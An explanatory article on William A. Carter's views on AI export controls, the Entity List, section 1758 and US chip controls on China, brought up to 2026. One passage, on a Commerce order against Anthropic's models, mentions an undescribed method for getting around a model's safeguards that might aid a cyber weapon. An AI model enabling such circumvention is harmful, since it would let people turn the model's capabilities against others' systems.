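# William A. Carter on AI export controls, semiconductors and US–China technology competition

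## Who is William A. Carter, and what was the export control debate he joined?

William A. Carter is a technology policy specialist who wrote about artificial intelligence (AI), China and US trade restrictions while he was a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, and deputy director of its Technology Policy Program. His main texts on these subjects date from 2018 and 2019, when the US government began to treat AI as a technology to keep from China. One of its main instruments was the export control, a legal rule that requires government permission to send certain goods, software or knowledge abroad or to foreign persons. Carter doubted that such rules would work well for AI, and he thought the United States had more to gain from investing in its own research, education and workforce than from trying to hold China back.

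Carter came to the subject from finance. According to Lawfare's *William Carter*, a biography from his CSIS years, he studied economics at New York University and worked at the Council on Foreign Relations, at a New York hedge fund and in the Investment Strategy Group at Goldman Sachs, where he wrote about how geopolitics affects markets. At CSIS he worked on cyber conflict, encryption, surveillance and AI, and took part in unofficial policy dialogues with China, Russia and Australia.

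Four texts are relevant to Carter's part in this debate. On January 9, 2018, he appeared before a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee with a written statement, *Chinese Advances in Emerging Technologies and their Implications for U.S. National Security* (2018), and in the discussion he warned against trying to control AI by listing technologies. In March 2018, *A National Machine Intelligence Strategy for the United States*, by Crumpler, Kinnucan and colleagues, called for a coordinated national strategy on research, industrial specialisation and the social effects of machine intelligence. Carter helped to launch the report, which was produced by CSIS and staff of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton. In *Smart Money on Chinese Advances in AI* (September 2019), Carter and Crumpler judged China's progress uneven but real, and advised Washington not to treat AI as a zero-sum contest.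 A month later they wrote *Understanding the Entities Listing in the Context of U.S.-China AI Competition*, a short CSIS commentary on new restrictions against Chinese AI companies. They doubted that the restrictions would much change how soon China could do without American chips.

CSIS takes no institutional positions, so these views are those of the people who signed the texts. William Crumpler, then a research assistant at CSIS, signed three of the four. Booz Allen Hamilton supported the March 2018 project, and the September 2019 report appeared in a series with general support from, among others, the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US Chamber of Commerce and Microsoft. Chip makers lose sales when export controls tighten, although general support for a series is quite different from paying for a particular conclusion.

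Carter was still at CSIS in October 2019. He had moved to Google by September 2022, according to *William Carter*, a profile from the Brussels think tank Bruegel that links him to its annual meetings that month. At Google he led policy on responsible AI and AI regulation. He appears to have later become AI policy lead for Google Knowledge and Information, the title given in SXSW London's speaker biography, *William Carter*. His last known public statements on export controls date from 2019.

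### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which control exports of dual-use items, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. The State Department handles weapons exports and the Treasury handles financial sanctions, as Cremean (2025) explains in the law journal note *AI Export Controls*.

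Suppose an American company wants to sell AI chips to Hikvision, a Chinese firm and the world's largest supplier of video surveillance equipment. The company first has to find out how the law classifies its chip. BIS's Commerce Control List describes items by their technical characteristics, and if the chip matches an entry that BIS restricts for China, the company needs a licence whichever Chinese firm is buying. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a study of later controls, shows how much the wording of an entry matters. The 2022 controls included a limit of 600 gigabytes per second on the speed at which an AI chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading American designer of such chips, then made a version for the Chinese market that exchanged data at 400, and in 2023 BIS restricted that version too.

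Whether an export needs a licence also depends on the buyer. American companies need a licence to export covered items to any organisation on the Entity List, which BIS created in 1997 to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. In testimony to a congressional commission on China, Hull (2023) described how the list's use widened to include large multinational companies, and how the addition of the telecommunications firm Huawei in 2019 made it widely known. In October 2019, BIS added 28 Chinese government bodies and companies, including Hikvision, over human rights violations against Uighur Muslims in Xinjiang. From then on, even an ordinary chip not on the technology list could require a licence if Hikvision was the customer.

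A seller that needs a licence can still make the sale if officials approve its application. Carter and Crumpler stressed this in the CSIS commentary, pointing out that BIS had given Huawei's suppliers a general licence for several broad categories of transactions and later extended it, so much of Huawei's American business carried on. The number of chips that reach a listed buyer therefore depends much more on how BIS handles licence applications than on the listing itself.

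Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, divide US export controls on AI and semiconductors into controls on listed items, end users, end uses (what a buyer will do with an item) and services. The difference between the first two matters most for Carter's arguments, because his doubts about listing AI in general do not automatically apply to a restriction on one named company.

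An export can also happen without anything leaving the country. If the chip company employs a Chinese engineer in California and shows that engineer controlled design information, the law treats the disclosure as an export to China, called a "deemed export." This is why a new entry on a technology list can affect university laboratories and hiring as well as shipping.

If Hikvision wanted to buy a chip company rather than its chips, the deal would fall to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for national security risk. The Treasury chairs CFIUS, and its other members include the Departments of Commerce, Defense, State, Justice and Energy. CFIUS examines deals, whereas BIS controls the movement of items and knowledge. At the House Armed Services Committee's January 2018 hearing, published as *China's Pursuit of Emerging and Exponential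 Technologies* (2019), Dean Cheng of the Heritage Foundation described CFIUS as a gatekeeper for purchases of existing companies and worried about investment funds that China might set up inside the United States. Carter, a witness at the same hearing, did not oppose controls in principle and favoured widening CFIUS's scope. He wanted it to consider "enabling commodities", inputs that might pose no great threat themselves but could help China develop one, though he cautioned that this would be very hard to do deal by deal.

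### Why Congress changed the law in August 2018

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) and the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) became law on August 13, 2018, as part of the annual defence bill. Concern about China was the main motive for both. ECRA was also meant to replace a 1979 statute that had been defunct for most of two decades, as the law firm Akin Gump explained the following month in *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018). Presidents had kept the export regulations in force by declaring an emergency and renewing it every year. ECRA gave the regulations a permanent basis but changed little for most exporters, because it largely wrote existing BIS practice into law.

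FIRRMA addressed a gap in CFIUS's powers. Hadzismajlovic (2019) describes the worry that emerging technologies not yet covered by export controls might reach China through investments in American firms. The bill its sponsors introduced would also have let CFIUS review outbound deals, such as a joint venture abroad in which an American company contributed its intellectual property.

Section 1758 of ECRA grew out of that proposal's failure. Under the original bill, CFIUS would have reviewed the joint venture in China between Hikvision and the chip company in the earlier example, along with many harmless ventures by other firms. But CFIUS would have had no say if the company had sold Hikvision the same designs under an ordinary contract. Akin Gump reports that a consensus formed in Congress that the bill would control both too much and too little. Congress instead left the matter to the export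 control system, which applies to technology transfers whatever the form of the deal, and required a more thorough search for technologies the system had missed.

The two laws remained connected because, as ArentFox Schiff's *CFIUS 2.0* points out, Congress in effect let the Commerce Department decide how far CFIUS's authority extended over minority investments involving emerging and foundational technologies. If Hikvision bought a small stake with a board seat, for example, CFIUS's power to review the purchase would depend partly on which technologies Commerce had listed.

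### What section 1758 orders

Section 1758 requires the president to set up a regular, ongoing process to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to US national security and not covered by existing controls. The Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State must take part and draw on public and classified information, what CFIUS learns from its cases, and BIS's advisory committees of outside experts. BIS then publishes any proposed control for comment.

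Congress did not define the two adjectives or name any technologies. Candidates mentioned in the debate included AI and machine learning, robotics, biotechnology, semiconductors and about a dozen others. BIS opened its consultation on emerging technologies in November 2018. In June 2021, *Unfinished Business* (Rafaelof 2021), a paper by an analyst at the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, still found a significant delay in forming the list.

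The part of the section that bears most directly on Carter's arguments is a set of three considerations, now at 50 U.S.C. 4817(a)(2)(B). Before it controls a technology, the government must take into account:

- the development of such technologies in foreign countries;
- the effect that the controls may have on their development in the United States;
- how effective the controls would be in limiting their spread to foreign countries.

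Before controlling the design of an AI chip, officials would have to ask whether firms in other countries were developing something comparable, whether American companies would lose the sales that pay for the next design and the foreign engineers who work on it, and whether the control would actually keep the technology from China. An economist would ask similar questions. However, the government only has to weigh the answers, so officials can reject the objections and still comply with the law. Akin Gump notes that the section does not forbid controls on technology under development abroad, and Cremean argues that courts will uphold the agencies' decisions on exports in any case.

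Section 1758 also does not oblige Commerce to require licences for finished items that go to regular customers, or for technology that would not enable the recipient to produce critical technologies. The section is therefore aimed more at knowledge of how to make a chip than at the finished chips a camera maker buys, which BIS has other powers to control. The State Department must also propose any new control to the relevant international export control groups each year for three years, since buyers tend to turn to other countries when only one country applies a control. If the other members refuse, Commerce has to decide whether to keep the control without them.

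One AI-related control went through this whole sequence. In January 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted software specially designed for training neural networks to analyse geospatial imagery. The United States sought agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods, but did not get it, and the control lapsed in January 2023. *Emerging Technology Division*, BIS's own tally, lists it as the only unilateral control under section 1758, against 46 that came through international groups.

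Carter's views on ECRA come from his testimony, given seven months before the president signed it, and the two 2019 texts, which came out more than a year after. Only the September 2019 report mentions the Act by name, and briefly. In their concluding chapter, Carter and Crumpler presented ECRA and FIRRMA as two major laws passed to curtail Chinese progress in AI, and wrote that they restricted investment in, and exports of, emerging and foundational technologies "including AI". This overstated what the law did at the time. By September 2019 BIS had used section 1758 for five items, among them microwave transistors, underwater acoustic equipment and space launch vehicles, and none of the five was an AI technology. Carter and Crumpler were reacting to what Congress evidently wanted, before the Commerce Department had written an entry for AI.

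## Can AI be put on an export control list?

Carter doubted that any list of technologies could cover the military uses of AI without harming the civilian economy. He said so on January 9, 2018, while answering questions from members of the House Armed Services subcommittee on emerging threats. His written statement for the hearing explained why the military could no longer expect to keep the best technology to itself.

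### The written statement

Carter began by noting that major defence innovations had once come from government laboratories, which gave the armed forces easy access to them and a monopoly on their use. By 2018, private companies produced most new strategic technologies. American policy still relied on controlling access to anything with a military application, and he wrote that most popular technologies met that standard, at least in theory. His examples were Fitbits, quadcopter drones, Google Maps and the song-identification app Shazam. Because the military could barely keep up with what companies were developing, he saw little chance of its controlling the most advanced products.

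Carter also thought that trying to control commercial products did harm. Labelling them "dual-use", he argued, only deters companies from working with the Defense Department, because they want to stay free to sell abroad. For example, a company that sells image-recognition software in forty countries might turn down a Pentagon contract if the work could bring its product under tighter export rules. The Pentagon would then have to pay a defence contractor to build a separate version, a practice that Carter called ineffective and wasteful. He gave no cases or figures on how often companies stay away for this reason. The argument is most convincing for products that a company adapts for military use, since the adaptation can bring stricter rules, while an off-the-shelf program keeps the same export classification whoever buys it.

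Carter concluded that the United States should stop assuming its military would have sole access to the best technology, and should try to adapt to new technology faster than its adversaries and use it better. He wanted the Pentagon's small programmes for buying quickly from technology companies to become its normal way of buying. The conclusion is weaker than the earlier steps in his argument because he did not consider the value of delay. Even a control that does not give anyone sole access can be worth having if it delays a rival for long enough to matter.

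### The exchange about lists

The warning about lists came when members asked about CFIUS and foreign investment. Ralph Abraham, a Louisiana Republican, asked what bureaucratic barriers could protect American technology. According to the House Armed Services Committee's transcript, Carter replied that AI's real value for national security lies in integrating technologies that might not seem very threatening individually. A weapon that finds its own targets might combine a commercial camera, object-recognition software, digital maps and a navigation program. An official reviewing one deal at a time would see only a camera company or a map company.

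Rick Larsen, a Democrat from Washington state, then asked how Congress could write a law broad enough to cover such technologies without having to respond to each new one. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, suggested requiring the executive branch to keep a regularly updated list of critical technologies. Larsen remarked that this was "kind of like what you do with export control". Dean Cheng, the third witness, answered that export controls showed what was wrong with the idea, because officials have every incentive to add technologies to a list and keep them there. He worried that a growing list would damage the investment climate on which American innovation depends.

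Carter agreed with Cheng that any such list tends to become all-encompassing. He compared AI to computers rather than to stealth or hypersonic weapons, which he thought were easier to control. He said the civilian uses of AI were so large that a list covering the technologies most important to national security would risk "crippling our future economic potential".

Carter's two answers together imply that a short list of plainly military items would miss the harmless-looking parts, while a list long enough to include them would cover much of the civilian economy. This problem arises only with technologies that have very wide civilian use, so it does not rule out lists in general.

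Scharre's proposal had advantages that Carter did not address. Officials could revise the list without a new law, and Scharre wanted them to review it periodically and report to Congress, which would put some pressure on them to justify each entry. Companies would also know in advance which deals were likely to attract attention. Scharre did not think that lists could stop everything, and later in the hearing he said of biotechnology that information spreads easily and is very hard to constrain.

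The witnesses were discussing a list for CFIUS, but their arguments soon applied to export controls too, because the laws that Congress passed seven months later tied the two together. Any technology that BIS controls as "emerging" automatically becomes a "critical technology" for CFIUS, as the law firm Covington explained in *Commerce Requests Comment on Criteria for Identifying Emerging Technologies* (2018).

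### What BIS did with the idea

In November 2018, BIS asked the public how it should identify emerging technologies. Its notice, *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*, named 14 broad categories, from biotechnology and quantum computing to logistics and 3D printing. The AI category had 11 entries, including neural networks, computer vision, speech recognition, machine translation, scheduling, game playing and AI chips. BIS was looking for specific technologies within these categories that it could control without harming American leadership, and it excluded fundamental research. Companies still had reason to worry, because BIS would have to require a licence to export any technology it chose to control to countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

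Matheny (2019), then director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told BIS that AI software was a poor target because it lacked a "crisp legal definition". He thought it impractical to list all the algorithms, model designs, datasets and other parts of an AI system. He also predicted that, under a vague rule, conscientious researchers would share less than the law allowed, which would slow research, while brazen ones would exploit the ambiguity to avoid complying. In *Comments to the Department of Commerce on Export Controls for Emerging Technologies*, Castro and New of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, urged the department to exclude AI and machine learning altogether.

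Matheny did support narrow controls on AI products designed for police and intelligence agencies, and on tools that authoritarian governments could use for censorship or mass surveillance. James Lewis, Carter's colleague and a senior vice president at CSIS, went further, calling stronger oversight of technology transfers to China essential in his *Comments to the Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*. Like Carter, he observed that the innovations that would shape military power now came largely from commercial companies. He thought most of these innovations were no more "dual-use" in the usual sense than cloth or steel.

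Lewis concluded that BIS should control AI mainly by who would receive it and for what purpose. Cold War controls had depended on technical thresholds, such as a computer's speed, which officials set by comparing the state of the art with what the Soviet Union could do. He expected such thresholds to go out of date quickly in fields like AI. For technologies whose military uses were still unclear, he proposed a catch-all rule covering transfers to Chinese military and security bodies, together with a list of named organisations. He would keep thresholds where officials could set them clearly, as with hypersonic weapons. He wanted no controls on fundamental research, which he thought much AI work resembled, and generally none on finished commercial goods.

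Lewis's proposal avoids much of Carter's dilemma because officials have to know who the customer is instead of deciding which kinds of AI are dangerous. Lewis conceded that a catch-all "may catch too much" and that the background of Chinese organisations can be hard to establish. A Chinese company with both civilian and military customers would be a difficult case under his system.

BIS never turned the AI category into a general entry. Its first control on AI software, the January 2020 rule on satellite photographs and other geospatial imagery, dealt with the problem of definition by controlling very little, even within that field. The rule applied only to software that combined several functions, including a graphical interface for marking objects such as houses or vehicles, so a program without the interface was not covered.

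BIS had placed the entry in a temporary category, where items expire unless officials renew them, and it lapsed in 2023 for that reason. An expiry date reverses the incentive Cheng warned about, because officials have to act to keep an item on the list.

In October 2020, BIS added six technologies to its export control list that the United States and its partners in the Wassenaar Arrangement had agreed to control. They included tools for extracting data from locked devices, software for monitoring communications, and suborbital craft. None was a general AI technology, but two were for making advanced chips: software for designing the masks that print circuit patterns, and know-how for finishing silicon wafers.

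In *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Carrick Flynn, also at CSET, thought export controls could do the most good in chip manufacturing. Flynn compared general-purpose AI software to a machinist's shop where developers make specialised tools. American companies were already giving this software away online, so a control would hurt American developers without keeping it from anyone. Existing rules could cover the specialised tools, such as a program for censorship. Chipmaking equipment, by contrast, is physical, expensive and very hard to copy. Companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands made about 94% of it, by Flynn's figures, and a single firm made a few dozen of the most advanced chip-printing machines each year at $116 million apiece.

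Flynn advised against broad export controls on chips until the equipment used to make them was controlled. When American restrictions kept Intel's processors out of a Chinese supercomputer, its builders used Chinese processors, and the machine was the world's fastest for two years. Matheny had made much the same argument to BIS a year earlier.

Controlling chipmaking equipment is a good answer to Carter's objection, since officials can define the machines precisely and only a few factories buy them. It also fits his remark that some technologies are easier to control than AI. But the equipment is several steps removed from the AI that a military might use, so controls on it work slowly and also affect civilian chipmakers. A 2026 article in Just Security argues that equipment controls still impose meaningful costs and delays, but that export controls can no longer determine which country leads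 in AI.

### Controls on AI models

By 2025 the government had a more specific target than "AI". The most capable systems were large models from a handful of companies, and each model consisted of weights, the billions of numbers learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model.

The Biden administration put some of these weights on the control list in January 2025 through the AI Diffusion Rule. The entry covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, which only the largest training runs reach. It did not apply to published weights, as the essay *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out, or to closed models less powerful than the best published one.

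A few very large models are easier to define than "AI" was in 2018. A developer can tell from its own records whether a training run passed the threshold, and the makers of scheduling software and translation apps are unaffected. But the threshold measures the computing used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model is. Lewis's objection to thresholds also applies, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing.

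The rule was never really tested, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The administration promised a replacement, but the law firm Jenner & Block, in *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, found the replacement's form and timing unclear.

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, requiring a licence before any foreign person could access its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it shut both models off for everyone. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) described the order as the first enforcement of export controls against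 access to an AI model.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied partly on section 1758, which also allows interim controls. The letter also cited a rule on military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, although the order applied to foreigners from every country. On June 26 the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5. Both models were available again on July 1.

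Commerce could name two products instead of defining AI, but it is much less clear that letting someone use a model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that a user sends a question and receives an answer without ever seeing the weights or the source code. BIS had advised companies since 2009 that remote use of software was generally not an export, and a bill to extend its authority to remote access was still before Congress when the letter went out. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. A control on the weights alone would have been easier to defend legally, according to Rozenshtein, but it would have affected few people besides Anthropic's foreign staff, and the company might have needed some of them to fix the problem.

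The problem was a method of getting around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said it could make a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. If Anthropic was right, the order removed a widely used product, but the ability that worried the government was still available in other public models.

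The episode supports Carter on the harm that controls can cause. An order aimed at foreigners deprived American customers of the models for almost three weeks, because both groups used the same product. It also shows how AI has changed since he testified. He had said AI's military value came from combining parts that looked harmless, but Mythos could find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them, which puts so much of the danger in one product that officials have something specific to control.

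US officials have since moved towards reviewing models before release. In August 2026 the administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for the most advanced models, which the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes as voluntary in name only. The government had not published the framework by mid-October, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) lists which models the framework covers among the things outsiders did not know. Companies outside the process therefore cannot check whether a model is covered, whereas they could have checked it against the 2025 threshold.

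Such controls are harder to apply to openly downloadable models. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Many of the strongest open models are also Chinese, so a US export rule does not stop their release. On OpenRouter, a service that connects software developers to many models, Chinese open models went from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to a majority in 2026, according to an article in Lawfare. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all AI users, but the figure shows that many developers are willing to switch.

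The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, asks in *Model Panic* whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily. For a closed American model, the answer depends on whether a comparable model is available to download. Until one is, a licence requirement can keep the capability from some foreign users. If the model finds software flaws, even a few months' delay could be valuable, because the owners of vulnerable systems could use the time to repair them, provided they have access to the model. The June 26 exemption restored access to Mythos 5 for some organisations that defend American infrastructure.

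## Would cutting China off from American chips slow it down?

In their October 2019 CSIS commentary on the Xinjiang listings, Carter and Crumpler doubted that cutting Chinese companies off from American technology would much change how soon China could make its own advanced chips. In October 2022, the United States went much further and began restricting sales to all of China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them.

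### The 2019 listings

Eight of the 28 listed organisations were technology companies. Besides Hikvision, they included iFlytek, which works on speech and translation, and SenseTime and Megvii, which develop facial recognition. The Chinese government had named some of them "national champions" and expected them to lead research in fields such as computer vision.

BIS gave human rights violations in Xinjiang as its reason for the listings. Carter and Crumpler wrote that "this is about Xinjiang first and foremost" and put competition second. They thought it would be a mistake to see the listings as a cynical attempt to hold back Chinese AI, even though BIS acted during a trade dispute and the listings hit some of China's most successful AI companies. The listings also suited the Trump administration's wider aim of protecting American interests in AI, because Chinese AI companies worked with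 the army and intelligence services and sold technology to repressive governments.

Carter and Crumpler gave no inside evidence of how officials decided, so this ranking of motives is their own judgement. The ranking affects what counts as success, because a rule meant to keep American parts out of surveillance in Xinjiang could work even if it did nothing to slow China's AI industry.

They expected the damage to depend on how readily BIS granted licences, as it had for Huawei's suppliers. BIS later became much stricter. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, report that most listed Chinese companies now face a "presumption of denial", meaning BIS will normally refuse a licence. BIS never listed more than 25 Chinese firms in a year before 2018, but it has averaged 140 a year since.

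The damage would also depend on what a company made. Hikvision needed specialised American components for its cameras and servers, so Carter and Crumpler expected it to suffer more than software developers such as Megvii and Yitu. Hikvision had already begun stockpiling parts and looking for other suppliers. The distinction between hardware and software was reasonable in 2019 but fits today's AI industry less well. Training a large model takes thousands of advanced chips, so a company that sells only software can depend on American hardware more than a camera maker does.

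### Would the listings backfire?

Carter and Crumpler thought the listings would probably lead China to speed up its plans for its own electronics supply chain, but that it had long wanted to end its dependence on American technology and would have kept trying whatever the United States did. They added that China would not necessarily succeed sooner, because making advanced chips takes know-how that money alone does not buy. China had spent tens of billions of dollars over decades and still could not produce high-end chips.

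By their figures, only 16% of the semiconductors used in China were made there, and Chinese firms made only half of those. Even Chinese experts conceded that the United States was two to three generations ahead in production, a gap that would take at least ten years to close. China was investing heavily in memory chips and in foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. But it had put comparatively little effort into replacing American processors, including the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia sells for AI.

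The American lead in chip production depended partly on foreign companies. Nvidia designs its chips, but a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures them. The United States therefore needs foreign companies to comply with its export controls to keep the best chips from China.

A bigger weakness is that the argument leaves out customers. Chinese AI companies had little reason to accept worse domestic chips while they could buy from Nvidia. Once they could not, domestic designers gained buyers, income and engineers who would report problems, all of which help a company acquire know-how. Controls could therefore ease one of the obstacles that Carter and Crumpler thought controls would leave untouched.

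They did not expect the obstacles to last forever. They wrote that China's commitment would "eventually bear fruit" and that the United States could not assume Chinese dependence would always give it leverage.

### A more optimistic account of Chinese policy

Carter had seemed more impressed by China's chip policy twenty-one months earlier, when his January 2018 testimony used high-end chips as an example of what Chinese industrial planning could achieve. A national investment fund had provided over $20 billion, alongside new tax policies and financing tools. He credited these policies with a "dramatic expansion", in which revenue grew by almost 20% in 2017, compared with 3.4% in the rest of the world. Chip design had also earned more than packaging and testing for the first time, which he took as a sign that China was moving into more sophisticated work.

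Carter's growth comparison is wrong because it mixes two years. His source, the TrendForce press release *Total Revenue of China's IC Industry to Grow Above Global Average* (2017), put Chinese growth at 19.39% for 2017, but the 3.4% was a forecast of worldwide growth in 2018. World chip revenue grew by 22.2% in 2017, as the research firm Gartner (2018) reported five days before the hearing. The industry association SEMI (2018) later gave 21.6%. China's industry therefore grew slightly more slowly than the world's in 2017.

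That does not show that Chinese policy had failed. A shortage of memory chips had inflated the world total, and the firms measured slightly different things, since TrendForce's Chinese figure included packaging and testing. TrendForce did expect China to grow by 19.86% in 2018, far faster than the world. It also put design overtaking packaging in 2016, a year earlier than Carter's date.

The two accounts are compatible on the basic facts. An industry can grow quickly and still be unable to make the best chips, and a design company can prosper while a foreign foundry makes its chips. China was also starting far behind. TrendForce expected China's chip industry to earn 518 billion yuan in 2017, while the country had been importing more than 1,400 billion yuan of chips a year.

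Carter's 2018 and 2019 views are harder to reconcile on what state money can do. In 2018 he thought it had produced technologically sophisticated companies, though he warned that central planning wasted resources and distorted markets. In 2019 he and Crumpler stressed how little decades of spending had achieved at the high end. The later view had better support, because the growth comparison behind the earlier one does not hold.

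### What listing does to a company

Albertson and colleagues at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, studied the 149 Chinese companies on the Entity List for which they had usable financial records, covering 2012 to 2024. They took each company's change in revenue from the year before it was listed to a later year, and subtracted the change over the same period at similar companies that BIS had not listed. If a listed company's revenue fell by 10% while its peers' grew by 20%, they would attribute the whole 30-point difference to the listing. This is reasonable only if the two groups' revenues would otherwise have moved in parallel, as they had before the listings.

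Over the five years after listing, companies' revenue was on average 58% lower than the comparison implied, total assets 36% lower and employment 33% lower. The researchers found no significant effect on profit or solvency, so listed companies shrank but did not appear closer to bankruptcy. Revenue fell faster in electronics and computing than in other industries. That fits Carter and Crumpler's expectation about hardware makers, although the study did not compare them with AI software companies.

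These effects are large, but the sample includes only companies that kept reporting for at least three years after listing, so it misses any that quickly failed. The researchers also could not see whether a company had moved business to a new affiliate that was not on the list.

It is also unclear how much China as a whole lost. The researchers suggest customers may have moved to unlisted companies. If many of those were Chinese, China lost much less than the 58% implies. The comparison would also exaggerate the damage, because the rivals' gains would widen the gap between the two groups.

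### Chip controls since 2022

The October 2022 rules covered chipmaking equipment as well as chips. If know-how was China's main obstacle, as Carter and Crumpler argued, equipment controls should slow it more than company listings do, because they make that obstacle harder to overcome.

BIS has had to keep revising the rules as buyers and sellers found ways around them. Chinese buyers had about a year to stock up on the slower chips Nvidia made for their market before BIS restricted those too. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the October 2023 changes as an effort to close loopholes and limit China's ability to buy and make high-end chips. From November 2023, companies headquartered in China needed a licence even for chips going to their offices abroad. According to Greenberg Traurig's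 *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, BIS restated this requirement in May 2026 because its decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule had left some doubt about it.

Chinese manufacturers have made progress under the controls. In 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with a processor that SMIC, China's largest foundry, had made on a 7-nanometre process. TSMC had introduced its own 7-nanometre process in 2018 and was two generations ahead by 2023. China could make fairly advanced chips sooner than a reader of the 2019 commentary might have expected, but it had not caught up. The commentary's estimate of at least ten years runs to 2029 at the earliest, so it is too soon to call it correct. Events in 2026 suggest that China has not closed the gap, so the estimate has not been proved wrong either.

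In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* ended the presumption of denial for Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip that was no longer the company's best, and for similar or weaker chips. BIS would now review sales case by case. The rule required exporters to certify that the United States had enough of the chips and that production for China would not take factory capacity from American customers. The chips also had to be independently tested in the United States, and the government could collect a 25% tariff as they passed through the country.

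By then Beijing was encouraging companies to buy domestic chips, mainly from Huawei. In July, Feng (2026) reported in *Game-changer?* that it was still set to allow limited H200 purchases, which analysts saw as a way to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" in Chinese AI. Li (2026) found in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible that month. The first chips arrived in August. According to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, each company's American licence was understood to allow up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland.

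Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that Nvidia stopped the sales in November, although they were still legal with a licence. Few H200s had entered China through official channels.

Many more Nvidia chips seem to have entered by other routes. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that reached China use more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity in total, according to a summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip needs one to two kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is around a million chips. Smuggling is hard to measure and this figure is second-hand, but even a fraction of it would far exceed the licensed deliveries.

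Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing any. A company in Beijing could rent computing time from a data centre in Malaysia and train a model there. The rule BIS published on November 19, 2026, requires a licence for advanced chips used in a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent company. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of processing performance. An H200 scores just under 16,000, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold.

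Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, which BIS considers likely routes for diversion to China. Many American-owned buyers are exempt from this requirement. BIS (2026) said the remote-access controls would bring rented computing into line with the existing limits on shipping chips. It is too early to know how well they will work. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers have delayed or cancelled since the rule, and thinks Chinese developers may move training back to China.

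### Lost American sales

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told the Associated Press that the company had held about 95% of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips before the controls (*Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall*, 2026). He also called Nvidia's Chinese competitors "giants". Huang had an interest in the argument because his company was losing the sales, but few people dispute that Nvidia once dominated the market.

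The loss has not stopped Nvidia from growing. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, about twice the figure a year earlier. It forecast $130 billion for the following quarter, assuming no revenue from AI chips for Chinese data centres, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). When chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell other customers the chips it cannot sell to China. The lost market would cost it more if demand elsewhere weakened or Chinese chipmakers began to compete with it abroad.

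Smaller suppliers may find it harder to replace Chinese customers. Albertson and colleagues cite research by Crosignani and others (2025), who found that American companies lost market value, profits and jobs after BIS restricted their Chinese customers. The Chinese companies replaced the lost suppliers with new ones in China and other countries.

### How far behind are Chinese AI models?

In December 2026, the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind the best American models available to the public. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that the first closed model to match the benchmark score of China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, 93 days before the December comparison. The gap was 64 days when Kimi came out on November 4, and it grows daily until a better open model appears. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026)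 found in September that open models in general were about four months behind closed ones.

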